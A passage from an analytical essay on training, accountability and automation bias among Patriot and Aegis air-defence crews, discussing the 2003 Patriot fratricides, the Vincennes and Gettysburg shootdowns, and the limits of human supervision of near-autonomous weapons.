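The comparison between Patriot and Aegis helped suggest the argument but can't prove it, because the services' missions, staffing and controls differed along with the rule. Patriot crews might have fired quickly under any rule because their targets were so fast, and junior people tend to defer no matter what their service teaches. Patriot's engagement logic, designed for a much emptier sky, probably also gave its crews more wrong labels to trust.

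The two services also differed in several ways at once. The Army combined trust in the machine with short training, while the Navy combined command responsibility with larger and more senior crews. Even if the Navy's record were clearly better, nobody could tell which of these differences was the reason.

The Patriot force's experience in 2003 is a slightly better test, because the equipment, the mission and most of the people stayed the same. The standby setting and then the loss of authority to fire made firing harder within days, but did not make anyone better at recognising a false track. The standby setting did not save the F/A-18. No more enemy missiles came after the later restriction, so any harm it did to missile defence never showed. Clark and McLemore, who describe that restriction as a switch to manual control, point out that it may not have been possible against a stronger enemy.

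That sequence fits the argument, but it consists of two measures and a few weeks of war, so the objection about confounding holds against using the two services as proof. The objection is weaker against the argument itself, which can also draw on the experiments with students and auditors. Armed forces could run a much better test in their own simulators by varying training and accountability separately and recording both wrong shots and missed threats. Researchers could then calculate d′ and the threshold for each group and see whether crews had become more skilled or only more cautious.

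### Trained crews also made mistakes

The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were trained, and their captains knew they would answer for every shot. If designing accountability and training together worked, one might expect these ships to have done better.

It is fair to object that neither crew had trained for the problem it met. The Vincennes's crew had little practice with airliners that ignored warnings, and the Gettysburg had spent very little time working with its own carrier. But this objection can become an excuse. After any accident, someone can find a case that the training left out and say that a better course would have prevented it, and an explanation that fits every failure doesn't help predict the next one.

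The argument for joint design is credible only if some result could count against it. One such result would be a crew that made as many mistakes as an ordinary crew despite having practised with the relevant fault, having time and a working way to check, and knowing it would be held responsible for checking. Neither ship's crew met all those conditions, so the two shootdowns don't refute joint design. They don't support it much either, because they show only what happened without it.

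No programme will prevent every accident. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways. Better crews may have fewer of these accidents, but a service that promises none will be tempted to blame the crew when the next one happens.

### Too fast to judge, too dull to watch

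A ballistic missile can leave an operator too little time to judge anything. More training can't add time, and more accountability only makes the operator more anxious in the time available. This objection is correct for the person at the console.

The duty then has to move to people who have time, such as the commander who decides when to allow automatic fire. Clark and McLemore propose the terms "restrained" and "unrestrained" AI so that a commander can announce plainly when a machine may act faster than people can follow. The argument for designing accountability and training together applies to that commander too, who needs to learn how often the system is wrong before answering for the decision to let it run. But the argument is then about commanders rather than operators, and moving the duty does not protect a friendly pilot who strays into range after the commander has decided.

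Hawley wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. Part of the problem is that it is hard to stay vigilant, but simulators also cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which a skilled person matters most. Gaube and colleagues reach a similar view of passive monitoring in civilian work, and they add that speed targets can reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly.

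Part of this doubt can be answered. Staying alert for a month is a different ability from judging a track well in one minute, and Hawley's own trial course, built on difficult cases, produced good results in judging tracks. A service can also give operators more to do, for instance by having them identify some tracks by hand even when the machine could do it. Shorter watches and good alarms would help too. But nobody has shown that these measures together make supervision reliable, so the doubt remains for long watches in which almost nothing happens.

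If Hawley is right about those watches, designing accountability and training together still gives a service some guidance. The service should not hold operators responsible for catching errors that no known training would enable them to catch. It would have to restrict where and when the weapon fires by itself, improve the machine, or take responsibility for the remaining errors itself.
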